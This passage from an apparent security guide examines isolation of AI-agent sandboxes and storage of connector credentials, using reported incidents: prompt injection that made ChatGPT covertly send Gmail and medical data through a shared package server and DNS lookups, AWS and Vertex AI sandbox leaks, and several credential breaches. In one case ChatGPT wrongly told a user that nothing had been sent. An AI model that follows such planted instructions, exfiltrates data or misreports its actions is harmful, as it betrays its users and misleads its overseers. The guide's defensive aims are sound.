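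Varonis tested only its own project and did not show that one Google customer could reach another. But a project often contains more than one party's work. If Switchyard had built A's and B's agents on Dialogflow in one project, an employee of A with permission to edit A's agent could have read the conversations between B's candidates and B's agent, even though Google's separation between projects worked.

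Switchyard therefore has to find out whether each vendor provides a separate sandbox for each customer, project, agent or session. If sandboxes are separated only by project, each of Switchyard's tenants needs its own project, and agents with different levels of trust inside one tenant may need separate projects too. The program that runs customers' code should also be out of that code's reach, either in a separate system, as in Anthropic's design, or at least in files that the code cannot change.

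Varonis found two further weaknesses in the shared environment that could be exploited without breaking the sandbox. The environment had unrestricted internet access, which bypassed the customer's own network limits, and it exposed an access token for one of Google's internal accounts.

### Why a sandbox should serve one session

Sharing can also happen over time. AWS's Lambda keeps a microVM for up to 12 hours and reuses it for many calls, one at a time. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that keeps counting from one call to the next because the program's memory persists. This is safe for Lambda's purpose, since each microVM serves a single customer's function. If Switchyard used one such function for all its tenants, B's session could start in the microVM that A's session had just used. B's code might find A's invoices in a temporary folder. Worse, A's code could have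 left a program running that waits for B's files.

Nobody can reliably find everything that a hostile script might have changed in a used sandbox, so destroying the sandbox is simpler than cleaning it. Destroying it also removes any foothold that an attacker gained during the session and lets security fixes take effect sooner. When AWS fixed the runc flaws, tasks launched after the update on Fargate, its managed container service, got the new version automatically (AWS, 2025). A sandbox that ran for months could have kept the old version.

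Speed is the usual argument for reusing sandboxes, but a platform can get most of that benefit from a *warm pool*, a set of sandboxes that it starts before anyone needs them. The average number it needs is the rate of new sessions multiplied by the start-up time. If Switchyard starts 40 sessions a second and a microVM takes 0.125 seconds to boot, it needs about 40 × 0.125 = 5 sandboxes in the pool. No customer's code has run in these sandboxes, so they carry nothing over from one customer to another, as long as the platform never puts a used one back in the pool.

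A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory and disk, from which a platform can quickly start new copies. Any password or document in memory at that moment goes into every copy. The copies also start with the same random-number generator state, so two customers could end up with the same secret key. Switchyard should take its shared snapshots before any customer's data enters the sandbox, and give each copy a new random seed when it starts.

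Hardware can keep data too. If Switchyard gives A's old disk space to B without erasing it, B may be able to read what A deleted. Encrypting each session's data with a new key solves this, because destroying the key makes the old contents unreadable. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear part of their memory between programs, and recovered another user's chatbot answers from it. Platforms should clear GPU memory whenever one customer's work ends, or reserve each GPU for one customer.

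Long tasks make it harder to define when a session is over. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) describes SPACE, the sandbox system behind the AI company Perplexity's agent. Each task gets its own Firecracker microVM, which users can pause, resume or split into several copies. SPACE saves memory and files as often as every minute and keeps them for up to a week. In one week it created more than 1.25 million sandboxes and reconnected to existing ones 11.9 million times, more than nine for each new sandbox. These figures and claims come from Perplexity itself, and the reuse is by the same user, so it doesn't mix tenants.

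The saved copies hold whatever the agent had in memory, so they need the same ownership checks as uploaded files. Perplexity keeps passwords and keys outside the sandbox and lets users encrypt the sandbox's data with their own key. Once a user revokes that key, new sandboxes can't read the data, which is why SiliconANGLE calls it "completely secure". A sandbox that is already running may still have the data in memory, so a user who wants to cut off access should also end the running session.

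## What can cross the boundary when the sandbox itself holds?

Even if Switchyard gives every session its own microVM, patches its hosts promptly and never reuses a sandbox, the code inside the sandbox still needs outside services. Tenant B's CV parser has to install software packages, look up network addresses and save its results. If Tenant A's code uses the same package server, data may pass from one tenant to the other through that server, even though neither has escaped its sandbox.

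A *covert channel* is a path that two programs use to communicate although nobody built it for that purpose. Anything that one program can change will work if the other can see the change. If B's code can rename a file on a shared server and A's code can read the name, B's code can send A's code a message through the filename.

An attacker who controls A's sandbox learns nothing by watching the common server unless something in B's sandbox puts B's data there. On an ordinary computer, the attacker would have to get a malicious program running on B's side, but on an agent platform a hidden instruction to B's agent may be enough, because the agent can write and run the program itself.

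Many covert channels are slow, which protects large files much better than short secrets. At one character a second, a million characters of CVs would take about eleven and a half days to cross, whereas a 40-character access token would take 40 seconds. An attacker can also instruct the agent to pick out the valuable sentence before sending anything, which makes slowness even less of an obstacle.

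### A shared clipboard between ChatGPT accounts

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published Alexey Bukhteyev's report on a channel between separate ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT starts a container when a task requires it to run code. These containers had no direct internet access and could not contact one another, but OpenAI let them download software libraries from an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software. Containers from different accounts used the same copy.

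Artifactory can attach properties, or small named values, to each item it stores. A company might use one to mark a package as approved. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials inside each container were enough to change some of these properties as well as read them. Check Point tested this by writing a value onto a stored file from one account and reading it from another, without needing to steal a password or gain extra rights. The researchers compared the result to a clipboard shared between isolated containers.

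To use the clipboard against someone, an attacker first had to get an instruction into that person's session. CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) lists three ways. The victim could send an ordinary message in a shared chat that the attacker had prepared, paste in a malicious prompt, or use a custom GPT with a hidden instruction. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files for others to use.

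The victim's session then picked up a task that the attacker had left in the package metadata, carried it out with the victim's permissions and wrote the result back. In Check Point's demonstration, while answering the user's ordinary question, ChatGPT also read data from the user's connected Gmail account and passed it to a container belonging to the other account. The answer contained no trace of the second task, but a small label, "Talked to Gmail", appeared beside it only after ChatGPT had read the mail, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). An observant user could therefore have discovered the theft but not prevented it.

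TechRadar's headline, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, is accurate only with two qualifications. An attacker could not pick a ChatGPT account and open its mailbox, and could reach only what the victim's session could. A user who had never connected Gmail therefore had no mail at risk, but their conversation and any uploaded files were still exposed.

The attack needed both a flaw in the platform and an attack on the agent. The planted instruction got the victim's data onto the clipboard. Without the clipboard, the instruction could still have misled the agent, but the attacker would have needed another way to get the results out. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". The company could completely fix only the platform flaw, by removing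 the shared server. It confirmed that it had retired the Artifactory copy, and the channel had already stopped working when Check Point finished its report.

Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that both cases began with the same internal server, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). Package servers are also exposed because they usually connect to the public internet on behalf of machines that can't. After JFrog fixed several flaws in Artifactory, ToolsLib (2026) warned that a flaw in such a server can turn it into an unintended way out.

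Custom GPTs also crossed a boundary inside a single account. Until May 2024, all the GPTs one person used ran in the same container, and each could read and overwrite the others' files, as Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* showed. ChatGPT kept different users apart, but a person who used a stranger's GPT was running the stranger's instructions in the same container as files meant for another GPT.

### Name lookups that left a closed sandbox

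Before a program can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address, the query goes through other servers to one the domain's owner has chosen. The owner can therefore see the name being looked up and choose the reply. A sandbox that can look up any name can send information to an outsider in the names it looks up and receive information in the replies, even if a firewall blocks every ordinary connection.

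ChatGPT's code sandbox had this weakness until early 2026. OpenAI had blocked web connections from it, and direct attempts to contact an outside server failed, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) found that name lookups still worked. The receiving end could be anywhere on the internet, so the thief didn't need a ChatGPT account, unlike in the later attack through the package server.

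Here too, the attacker first had to get an instruction into the conversation. The victim might paste it in as part of a prompt from a website, or open a custom GPT that contained it. Every later message could then leak. The attacker could ask for the victim's own words, text from uploaded files, or ChatGPT's summaries and conclusions, which are shorter and often more valuable.

Many people already copy "best prompts for work" from blogs and forums, and Check Point identified an even better lure, a prompt that promises to unlock paid features for free. Someone who expects such a trick to look strange is less likely to suspect long, unreadable passages. A person trying to use a service for free can therefore become a victim of data theft. Switchyard could reasonably tell its customers that no prompt can change their subscription and that any text claiming to do so is suspect.

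Check Point built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received a medical assessment. The patient's identity and the assessment then went to the researchers' server through domain name lookups. ChatGPT normally shows the user the destination and asks for approval before a GPT sends data to an outside service, but it did not ask here because it did not treat a lookup as sending data. When the user asked whether the information had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not.

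That reply was false, but the model had no record of the network traffic to check, so an investigator should look at the network records instead of relying on the model's account. Check Point also used the channel to send commands into the container and get back the output. Those commands bypassed the model, so its safety training and the checks on its replies had no effect on them.

Check Point reported the problem to OpenAI, which said it had already found the cause itself. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than a month before publication. By June, researchers had found the package-server channel in the same product. The earlier fix did not close this channel because the two faults had different causes.

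### AWS and the meaning of "complete isolation"

BeyondTrust (2026), which sells access-management software, found the same kind of opening in AWS's Code Interpreter, a service that other companies build on. Code Interpreter runs code for customers' agents in Firecracker microVMs, and BeyondTrust praised that separation. Customers choose how much network access the code gets, and AWS had described one option, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's researcher, Kinnaird McQuade, found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names, and used the lookups to control the sandbox from outside and copy data out of it.

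The attacker's code had to be running in the sandbox already. It could get there through a hidden instruction in an uploaded spreadsheet, or through a compromised version of one of the more than 270 outside packages that the service includes. How much the attacker could take depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all the files, database tables and stored secrets in the customer's account.

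AWS reproduced the problem within days of the report on 1 September 2025 and deployed a fix on 1 November. By 17 November it had withdrawn the fix, citing "other factors". On 23 December it told McQuade that it would change the documentation instead. A week later it gave him a $100 gift card and scored the problem's severity at 7.5 out of 10, although it did not consider the problem a defect.

AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected. It explained that Sandbox mode allows name lookups so that code can use Amazon S3, AWS's file-storage service, and that customers who want complete isolation should use VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in a private network the customer controls. BeyondTrust replied, in effect, that customers had relied on a clear promise. It published its findings on 16 March 2026 and advised customers to move sensitive work to VPC mode.

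Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, had found the opening independently. Its researchers noticed that the sandbox could send logs to S3. Doing so requires looking up S3's address, so they tested whether the sandbox could look up other addresses. They support AWS's account of why lookups were available, but say that customers often gave Sandbox-mode interpreters powerful permissions they would never have given to one with open internet access.

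BeyondTrust had the stronger case. Storage requires lookups only of S3's own names. AWS was entitled to offer a mode with limited access, but until it changed the documentation, customers had no way to know that they had chosen one. AWS also weakened its own explanation when it blocked the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after publication. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirmed that S3's names still worked afterwards and others did not, so storage had never depended on open lookups.

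Some accounts of this case are out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, published before the fix, says that AWS changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch. BeyondTrust has added the fix to its own article, but some older passages there still say that AWS declined to make one. AWS's *Resource management* now says that Sandbox mode gives "limited external network access to AWS services", including S3.

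### Listing every service the sandbox can reach

In all these cases, the engineers had closed the obvious way out and left open a service that the sandbox needed for its work. A defender should therefore start with an inventory of everything that code in a sandbox can contact, including services that customers never see. Part of Switchyard's might look like this:

| Service | Why the sandbox needs it | What could get out | Restriction |
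|---|---|---|---|
| Package server | To install libraries | Anything one session can write there and another can read | Read-only access to a fixed set of packages |
| Name lookups | To find network addresses | Information in the names themselves | Answers only for listed hosts |
| File storage | To save results | Files sent to someone else's storage | Access only to the tenant's own storage |
| Log collector | To report errors | Text that another tenant can read in a shared log | Permission to add entries but not read them |

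Settings pages are a poor basis for such a list, since AWS's own page wrongly described a sandbox as having no external access. Switchyard should run a test program inside a real sandbox and record what it can contact. The security blog haitmg.pl did this with AWS's interpreter, running the same code in each network mode to try name lookups, direct connections and calls to AWS's own services. It also warns that automated audits find only the interpreters customers create and miss AWS's ready-made default ones. A company that relied on such an audit could have an incomplete list without knowing it.

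The two-account test for missing permission checks can cover these services too. A program in A's sandbox leaves a harmless marker in every service it can write to, and a program in B's sandbox looks for it. If B's program finds the marker, there is a channel between the two sandboxes. Bukhteyev's first check on ChatGPT worked this way, and Switchyard can repeat it automatically after each release. Software updates may add fields that sandboxes can write to, so a server that passed earlier could fail after an update.

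### Removing the shared place to write

Giving each tenant its own package server would have prevented the clipboard, because A and B would have shared no server. That is expensive with a thousand tenants, most of whom install the same few libraries. Read-only access to a shared server costs far less. The containers on ChatGPT needed to download packages but not to label them, so a credential without write permission would have removed that channel without breaking downloads.

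Even with read-only access, a tenant can change what a package server holds, because many servers fetch a missing package from the internet the first time someone requests it. Another tenant may be able to notice the change, and the fetch sends the package's name to an outside registry. Switchyard can avoid both problems by preloading a fixed set of approved packages and refusing requests for anything else. This is less convenient, but it also guards against malicious packages. Customers who need unusual packages could have their own server.

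### Controlling lookups and destinations

Switchyard should run a name server that answers only for approved hosts and refuses all other queries without forwarding them. If a filter forwards a query and then discards the reply, the information has already left. The sandbox may not need to do lookups at all, because it can give the site's name to a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox, which can check the name against the approved list before looking up the address.

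Customers of a large vendor may have to set up DNS filtering themselves. A private network does not automatically filter name lookups, and the lookups may bypass a firewall for web traffic. Unit 42 reports that AWS customers in VPC mode can add a separate DNS firewall to stop data leaking this way. Logs also help, since an accounting script that suddenly looks up hundreds of unfamiliar names deserves investigation. But an alert only limits a theft in progress, so blocking should come first.

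The short list of permitted hosts that Anthropic recommends is called a *destination allowlist*. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes how AWS customers can enforce one by domain name with a network firewall. An allowlist is a strong control when the only site on it is the tenant's own, such as A's bookkeeping system.

The same list offers much less protection when it includes a service that anyone can join. Suppose A's list permits a storage service where both A and the attacker have accounts. A filter that checks only the domain allows uploads to either account. Code-hosting sites, form builders and model providers can have the same weakness, because the domain identifies the company that runs the service, not the customer who receives the data.

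Sonrai Security found that the storage access AWS deliberately leaves open in Sandbox mode is not confined to the customer's own storage. Sonrai does not call this a vulnerability. AWS documents the access as a feature, can't know in advance which storage each customer needs, and could break working systems by restricting it now, so customers have to set the limits. Sonrai recommends VPC mode, with a policy on the connection to S3 that allows only named storage locations. Tightening the interpreter's own permissions is still worthwhile, but it doesn't replace that policy.

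Switchyard needs the equivalent for every shared service on its allowlist. Its proxy should check which account a request will affect as well as which site it goes to. Encryption usually hides the account from a simple firewall, so the proxy has to decrypt the request, remove any credentials the sandbox supplied and add the tenant's own. If the proxy can't do this for a service, that service should come off the default allowlist, and customers who need it should have to turn it on.

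Even when the sandbox holds, an agent can send data through a service that its user has legitimately connected. An allowlist that permits email doesn't prevent an email to the wrong person, so that risk has to be addressed by limiting the connector's actions. Tenants can help by disconnecting services they no longer use. CNews also advises ChatGPT users to turn on the "Always ask" setting for connected apps where it is available. Unlike the Gmail label, a permission request appears before the agent reads anything, so the user can still refuse.

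## How are stored credentials taken, and what does a vault protect?

Tenant A's agent can read the firm's mailbox because Switchyard holds a credential that the email provider accepts. A thief who copies that credential can usually use it from any computer, without going through Switchyard.

Most connectors get their credentials through *OAuth*, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to her account at another without revealing her password. An employee of A signs in at her email provider and approves the permissions Switchyard requested. The provider then sends Switchyard an access token, which typically opens the mailbox for about an hour, and a *refresh token*, which lasts much longer. Switchyard exchanges the refresh token for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Services without OAuth usually issue an *API key*, a fixed string that works until somebody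 replaces it.

### How a vault stores and uses a credential

If Switchyard encrypted every credential with one key, anyone who obtained that key and a copy of the database could read them all. *Envelope encryption* avoids this. Switchyard creates a separate key for A, encrypts A's refresh token with it, and then encrypts A's key with a master key. The database holds only the two encrypted values. A key-management service holds the master key and decrypts small values on request, but never releases the key itself. A thief who copies the database can't read the credentials, and if A's key leaks, B's credentials are still safe.

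When A's agent needs the week's messages, the request takes these steps:

1. Code in A's sandbox asks the proxy for the messages. The request identifies the session but contains no credential for the mailbox.
2. The proxy looks up the session in Switchyard's records and confirms that it belongs to A and may use that mailbox.
3. The proxy asks the *broker*, the component that issues short-lived access tokens, for one that opens the mailbox.
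4. The broker has the key-management service decrypt A's key, uses that key to decrypt the refresh token, and exchanges the refresh token at the email provider for an access token.
5. The proxy adds the access token to the request, sends it to the provider and returns only the messages to the sandbox.

*Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) describes a vault of this type at Composio, which runs connectors for other companies' agents. Composio gives each customer project its own key and decrypts a credential only during a call, in a container that exists only for that call. Customers can't retrieve the access tokens. If they need an operation that Composio doesn't offer as a tool, they send the request to Composio, which adds the credential. Some customers keep the master key in their own cloud account, so they can make all their stored credentials unusable at once without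 waiting for Composio.

Anthropic's vaults work similarly. Levi notes that the secret fields are write-only, so even the customer who stored a key can't read it back. Pluto Security, which tested the service from outside, confirmed that vault credentials never entered the sandbox. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the access token while setting up the sandbox, and the agent can then fetch and send code without handling the token. A platform that copies this should check that the token doesn't end up in the repository's settings file, which programs in the sandbox can normally read.

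Using separate keys adds very little time. HashiCorp, which sells vault software, reports that its customer Ariso derives separate keys for each organisation, user and session from one master key. The median operation took 0.46 milliseconds inside the vault, excluding network time.

The broker is the weak point, because someone who controls it can ask the key-management service to decrypt any tenant's key. Switchyard should therefore make the broker accept requests only from the proxy. Switchyard should also tie each encrypted entry to its tenant's identifier, which common encryption methods support, so that decryption fails if somebody copies tenant B's entry into tenant A's record.

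### Keys in environment variables

Many developers use a simpler method and put the key in an *environment variable*, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Developers adopted this method because it keeps keys out of source code. But any programs that the first one starts normally inherit the value, and in an agent's sandbox the model may have just written those programs.

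Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that many tools for the Model Context Protocol kept long-lived API keys unencrypted on disk, often in files that any user of the machine could read. The tools included official connectors for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps.

| | Key in an environment variable | Vault and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the credential | Most programs in the sandbox | The broker and the proxy |
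| What hostile code can take away | The key itself | Only the data that the proxy returns |
| How to replace it | Restart every sandbox that has a copy | Change one vault entry |
| Who can log its use | The outside service | The proxy and the outside service |
| Whether a hostile instruction can misuse it during the session | Yes | Yes, within the session's permissions |

A vault makes credentials easier to replace because sessions don't keep their own copies. According to Levi, Anthropic's service looks up credentials again at intervals during a session, so a new key reaches running agents without a restart.

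Some programs won't start without a key in the environment. Switchyard can give them a placeholder that the outside service doesn't accept, and the proxy can replace it with the real credential in outgoing requests. But the placeholder is a credential for the proxy, so it matters where it works and for how long.

### Perplexity Computer: an access token that worked on a laptop

In March 2026 the security researcher Yousif Astarabadi announced on X that he had unlimited use of Claude, Anthropic's model, at Perplexity's expense. PiunikaWeb reported the dispute that followed. Perplexity's agent, Perplexity Computer, ran in a sandbox and used Claude as a coding assistant. The assistant needed a credential to reach the model, and Astarabadi copied it after six other attempts failed. He used it from his own laptop, saw no charges on his account and concluded that he had Perplexity's master API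 key.

Denis Yarats, a co-founder of Perplexity, replied that Astarabadi had copied a temporary access token tied to Astarabadi's own account. Perplexity sends its Claude traffic through its own proxy, which charges each request to the user. The session had produced 197 billing events, but the charges appeared after a delay, which is itself a metering weakness. Perplexity revoked the token as soon as it saw the post, and Astarabadi accepted the correction about billing.

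The design had therefore contained most of the damage. Astarabadi had no master key, and the report gives no evidence that he could reach other customers. But his remaining objection was sound, because the access token had worked outside the sandbox. He warned that a malicious web page might trick another user's agent into revealing its access token, which a stranger could then use from anywhere until it expired. He did not demonstrate that attack, but it is reasonable to worry about a working credential in a sandbox where an agent reads web pages.

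An ordinary access token works for whoever presents it. *Token binding* makes it work only together with a private key that its rightful holder keeps. Two internet standards describe how to do this:

- Under RFC 8705, published in 2020, the program presents a digital certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. The access token is linked to a fingerprint of that certificate, and the service refuses the request if the two don't match.
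- Under RFC 9449, published in 2023 and known as DPoP, the program signs a short statement for every request. The statement contains the web address, the time and a fingerprint of the access token, and the service checks the signature against the key to which it bound the access token.

Google uses DPoP for its agents. Levi reports that Google gives each agent a 24-hour certificate and binds the agent's access tokens to it, so a token copied out of the runtime doesn't work elsewhere.

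Binding only helps if the private key is harder to copy than the access token. If both are in files in the sandbox, a thief will take both. The key belongs in a component outside the sandbox that signs on request and never releases the key. If Perplexity had bound its access tokens this way, Astarabadi could not have used one from a laptop. Perplexity runs the proxy that receives these requests, so it could also have accepted each access token only from the sandbox it was issued for. Hostile code inside the sandbox could still have used the access token until the session ended.

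### Vertex AI: an identity the customer never created

Removing keys from the sandbox doesn't help if code there can request a new credential. Cloud machines often include an internal service that gives programs on the machine the credentials of the account they run under. Developers then don't have to store keys, but any hostile program on the machine can request the same credentials.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (Palo Alto Networks, March 2026) examines agents on Google's Vertex AI platform. By default, each agent ran under an account that Google created and managed for the customer's project. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested this account's credentials, then used them from outside the agent. They could read every file in the project's cloud storage, although the agent's job required none of them. The credentials also gave them access to some of Google's own private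 software. Researcher Ofir Shaty warned that such an agent could become a "double agent" that appears to do its job while it steals data (The Hacker News, 2026).

The access tokens also had a very broad *scope*, the list of services for which a token is valid. The scope could include Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit it. This did not expose anyone's mail, because the account also needed permission to use those services, which it didn't have by default. But if an administrator had later granted that permission, the scope would not have limited the damage.

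Unit 42 worked in its own project, and Google confirmed that the account could not alter the software images that other customers use. The finding therefore doesn't show that one Google customer could read another's files. The most likely victim is a company that deploys a ready-made agent from a stranger. As with Dialogflow, Switchyard would also be at risk if it ran A's and B's agents in one project.

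Short-lived credentials would have helped little here, because the agent could request a new one at any time. The remedy is least privilege. Google advises customers to replace the default account with their own account that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also revised its documentation and changed how its development kit deploys agents. BeyondTrust had found the same problem with a broad default role when it tested AWS's Code Interpreter, so Switchyard should check the default account of every vendor it uses.

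### Moltbook: 1.5 million access tokens in a readable table

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and send one another messages. It issues each registered agent an access token, and anyone who holds the token can post as that agent. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that on 31 January 2026 researchers found that anyone on the internet could read the table of these tokens, about 1.5 million in all. Jameson O'Reilly, another researcher, found the fault independently.

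Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. Websites built on Supabase include a key in the pages they send to visitors, which is safe if row-level security limits what the key can access. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the public key gave access to everything, including 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some messages contained working OpenAI API keys, so Moltbook's mistake also put OpenAI accounts at risk.

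The key also allowed changes to the site's data. Moltbook's first repair blocked access to the most sensitive tables, but Wiz could still edit any post on the site. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have hidden instructions for them in a popular one. Moltbook made the last fix a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

Row-level security would have closed the hole, but Moltbook also had no need to store the access tokens in readable form. A platform that issues its own tokens only has to recognise them, so it can store a *hash* of each one, a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original because the token is too long and random to guess. When an agent presents its token, the server hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. If Moltbook had done this, a thief who read the table would have gained nothing usable.

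Hashing doesn't work for the refresh token to A's mailbox, because Switchyard has to present the original token to the email provider. Switchyard should therefore hash the credentials it issues and encrypt those it receives. Many providers issue keys in recognisable formats, so Switchyard can scan for those keys when people paste them into messages or memory and remove them before saving the text.

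### When a connector provider is breached

A company that manages connections for many others collects their credentials in one place, so a single mistake can affect many customers. Smithery, which hosts tools for the Model Context Protocol, built and ran code that its customers sent. In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian found that one build setting accepted a folder outside the customer's own code. GitGuardian used this to read a file containing Smithery's access token for its cloud provider, Fly.io.

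Smithery needed that access token only to store finished software images, but the token also let its holder run commands on Smithery's machines. It gave access to more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them customers' tool servers. GitGuardian recorded the traffic to one server and found an API key that a user had sent with a request. Smithery fixed the flaw within two days of GitGuardian's report, and GitGuardian found no sign that anyone else had used it.

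Narrower token permissions would have done the most to limit the damage in this case. A thief could still have misused a token valid only for storing images, but could not have used it to run commands on every server. GitGuardian also notes that most of these tools used fixed API keys instead of OAuth, so a thief could have kept using stolen keys long after the fix.

Composio suffered a real attack on 21 May 2026, when somebody got into an internal agent that monitored its systems and reported connector failures. According to Composio (2026), the attacker used that agent to reach the automated systems that repair connectors, then registered malicious tools in the sandbox where Composio executes tool calls, and was eventually able to run any code there.

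Composio lists 5,001 exposed GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail and a few for other services. Together they made up about 0.3 per cent of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache that contained 5,241 of Composio's own API keys. Until Composio removed the option after the breach, customers could turn off a masking setting and have its API return stored access tokens, so a thief with the right API key might have collected those too.

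Better database encryption would probably not have stopped an attacker who ran code where Composio used the credentials. Running each call in a separate container, which O'Leary describes in the current design, helps because it keeps other customers' credentials out of the container where a hostile tool runs. Composio now also stores only hashes of its API keys, so a thief who copied the hashes could not use them. The internal agent deserves as much attention as the vault because it could reach systems that could change connectors for everyone. A maintenance agent should only be able to propose such a change for an engineer to apply.

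Companies that used Composio had to explain the breach to their own customers. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the attacker obtained GitHub access tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent customers without breaking into Hyperagent itself. Mintlify (2026) replaced customers' credentials for its Slack agent as a precaution. Its GitHub and GitLab connections were not affected because it had never run them through Composio.

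A breach can also reach a company that was never a customer. In March 2026 an intruder got into the cloud systems of Context.ai, which offered an AI office suite to consumers. Context.ai's *Security Update* says that the intruder probably took users' OAuth access tokens and used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, the cloud company. A Vercel employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and, according to Field Effect, approved "Allow All" permissions. Trend Micro reports that the attackers then reached Vercel's internal systems and exposed environment variables from some customers' projects. Narrower permissions might have stopped the attack at the first step, before it affected Vercel's customers.

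There have been several other cases:

- Klue, a market-intelligence company, noticed an intruder in its integration systems on 12 June 2026. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reported that the attacker had reached customers' sales records in Salesforce and similar services. At least five cybersecurity companies confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*.
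- OpenCode's Console lets a team share access to AI models without giving each member the API keys. In October 2026 an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was retiring and may have taken the stored keys of 1.4 per cent of Console users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). Some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000, as Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) relays.
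- WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev disclosed breaches by early November. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported that hackers were collecting access tokens for AI models in order to run the models at other people's expense.

The OpenCode case complicates the advice to use a vault, because the Console did keep keys away from individual users. But central storage lets one intruder take many keys at once, and an old copy in a forgotten system is as useful to a thief as the current one. When Switchyard moves to a new vault, it should destroy the old vault's keys on the same day and replace the credentials it held.

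### Why deleting a connection may not cancel it

After a theft, the platform has to make the stolen credentials stop working at the outside services, which can be difficult. Composio revoked access tokens across about 100 connectors, but it could not cancel most of its customers' API keys for outside services, because those services gave it no way to. It had to ask end users to replace them, and it contacted more than 50 companies to flag keys that might have leaked. Revocation also failed for some OAuth connections. For example, Google refused to revoke certain access tokens that a company's administrator had approved for the whole organisation.

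Customers can easily misunderstand the delete button too. O'Leary explains that deleting an account from Composio immediately stops further calls through Composio but by default does not ask the outside service to revoke the access token. Someone who had already copied the token could keep using it. Switchyard should revoke the token by default and tell the customer when the outside service doesn't support revocation.

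Short-lived access tokens close part of this gap. Composio advised customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, and it announced about two days later that it was revoking the API keys from the exposed cache. An access token that lasted an hour would have expired long before then. However, a short lifetime gives little protection if the thief also takes the refresh token, so the refresh token should never leave the broker.

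The broker can also help after a breach if it records which credential it issued, for which tenant and session, and when. Switchyard could then give each affected tenant an exact list of the credentials involved. Without that record, it would have to warn every tenant and cancel every credential, which would interrupt honest customers' work. Composio deleted every API key created before 11 p.m. on 22 May, and any customer who had not yet made a new one lost service.

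### What an injected agent can do with a credential it never sees

Suppose Switchyard has built all of this, and an invoice contains malicious instructions for A's agent to forward the firm's correspondence to a stranger. The agent sends the proxy a request to email it. The session is genuine and the mailbox belongs to A, so the proxy adds the access token and the provider sends the message. Check Point's Gmail demonstration also relied on a legitimate connection.

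A vault doesn't stop an attacker from instructing the agent to misuse a credential, because it supplies the credential whenever an authorised session requests it. The agent is a confused deputy whether or not it can see the access token. However, the vault shortens the attack. An attacker with a copied refresh token might read A's mail for months, but one who can only instruct the agent loses access when the session ends or somebody notices the requests in the proxy's log.

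The permissions the proxy enforces determine how much damage is possible in the meantime. In Composio's design, an administrator sets the maximum permissions for the organisation, and each session gets a subset. A developer can also switch off single tools, or all those marked as destructive. Ordinary code checks these rules on every request, so they apply regardless of what the model has read. This is the strongest available control over an injected agent, but only if somebody sets the permissions for each task instead of giving every session access to everything A ever connected.

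For the weekly invoices, A's agent needs to read messages in one folder and create draft entries in the ledger, but not to send email. With only those permissions, the proxy blocks the agent if it tries to follow the instruction to forward correspondence. The same invoice could still cause the agent to enter a false amount or a new bank account for a familiar supplier, because writing to the ledger is part of the task.

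Approval steps are meant for actions like these, which the task requires but which would be harmful if done wrongly. O'Leary says that Composio leaves approval to the customer's own application. Levi notes that the person who builds an OpenAI Workspace Agent can turn off its default approval step for individual actions. Google is previewing a further check, which compares each proposed tool call with rules written in ordinary language. In Google's example, a user asks for a summary of her calendar, the agent tries to send an email, and the check rejects the call. Rules in ordinary language can be misapplied, so they should supplement fixed permissions, not replace them.

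The risk also depends on whose credential the agent uses. An OpenAI Workspace Agent can use each user's own connection or one that everybody shares, but an agent in Slack must use shared connections. If the agent's builder shared a personal mailbox, colleagues who can message the agent may be able to use that mailbox through it. OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to the organisation rather than a person and can be restricted by an administrator to the agent's job.

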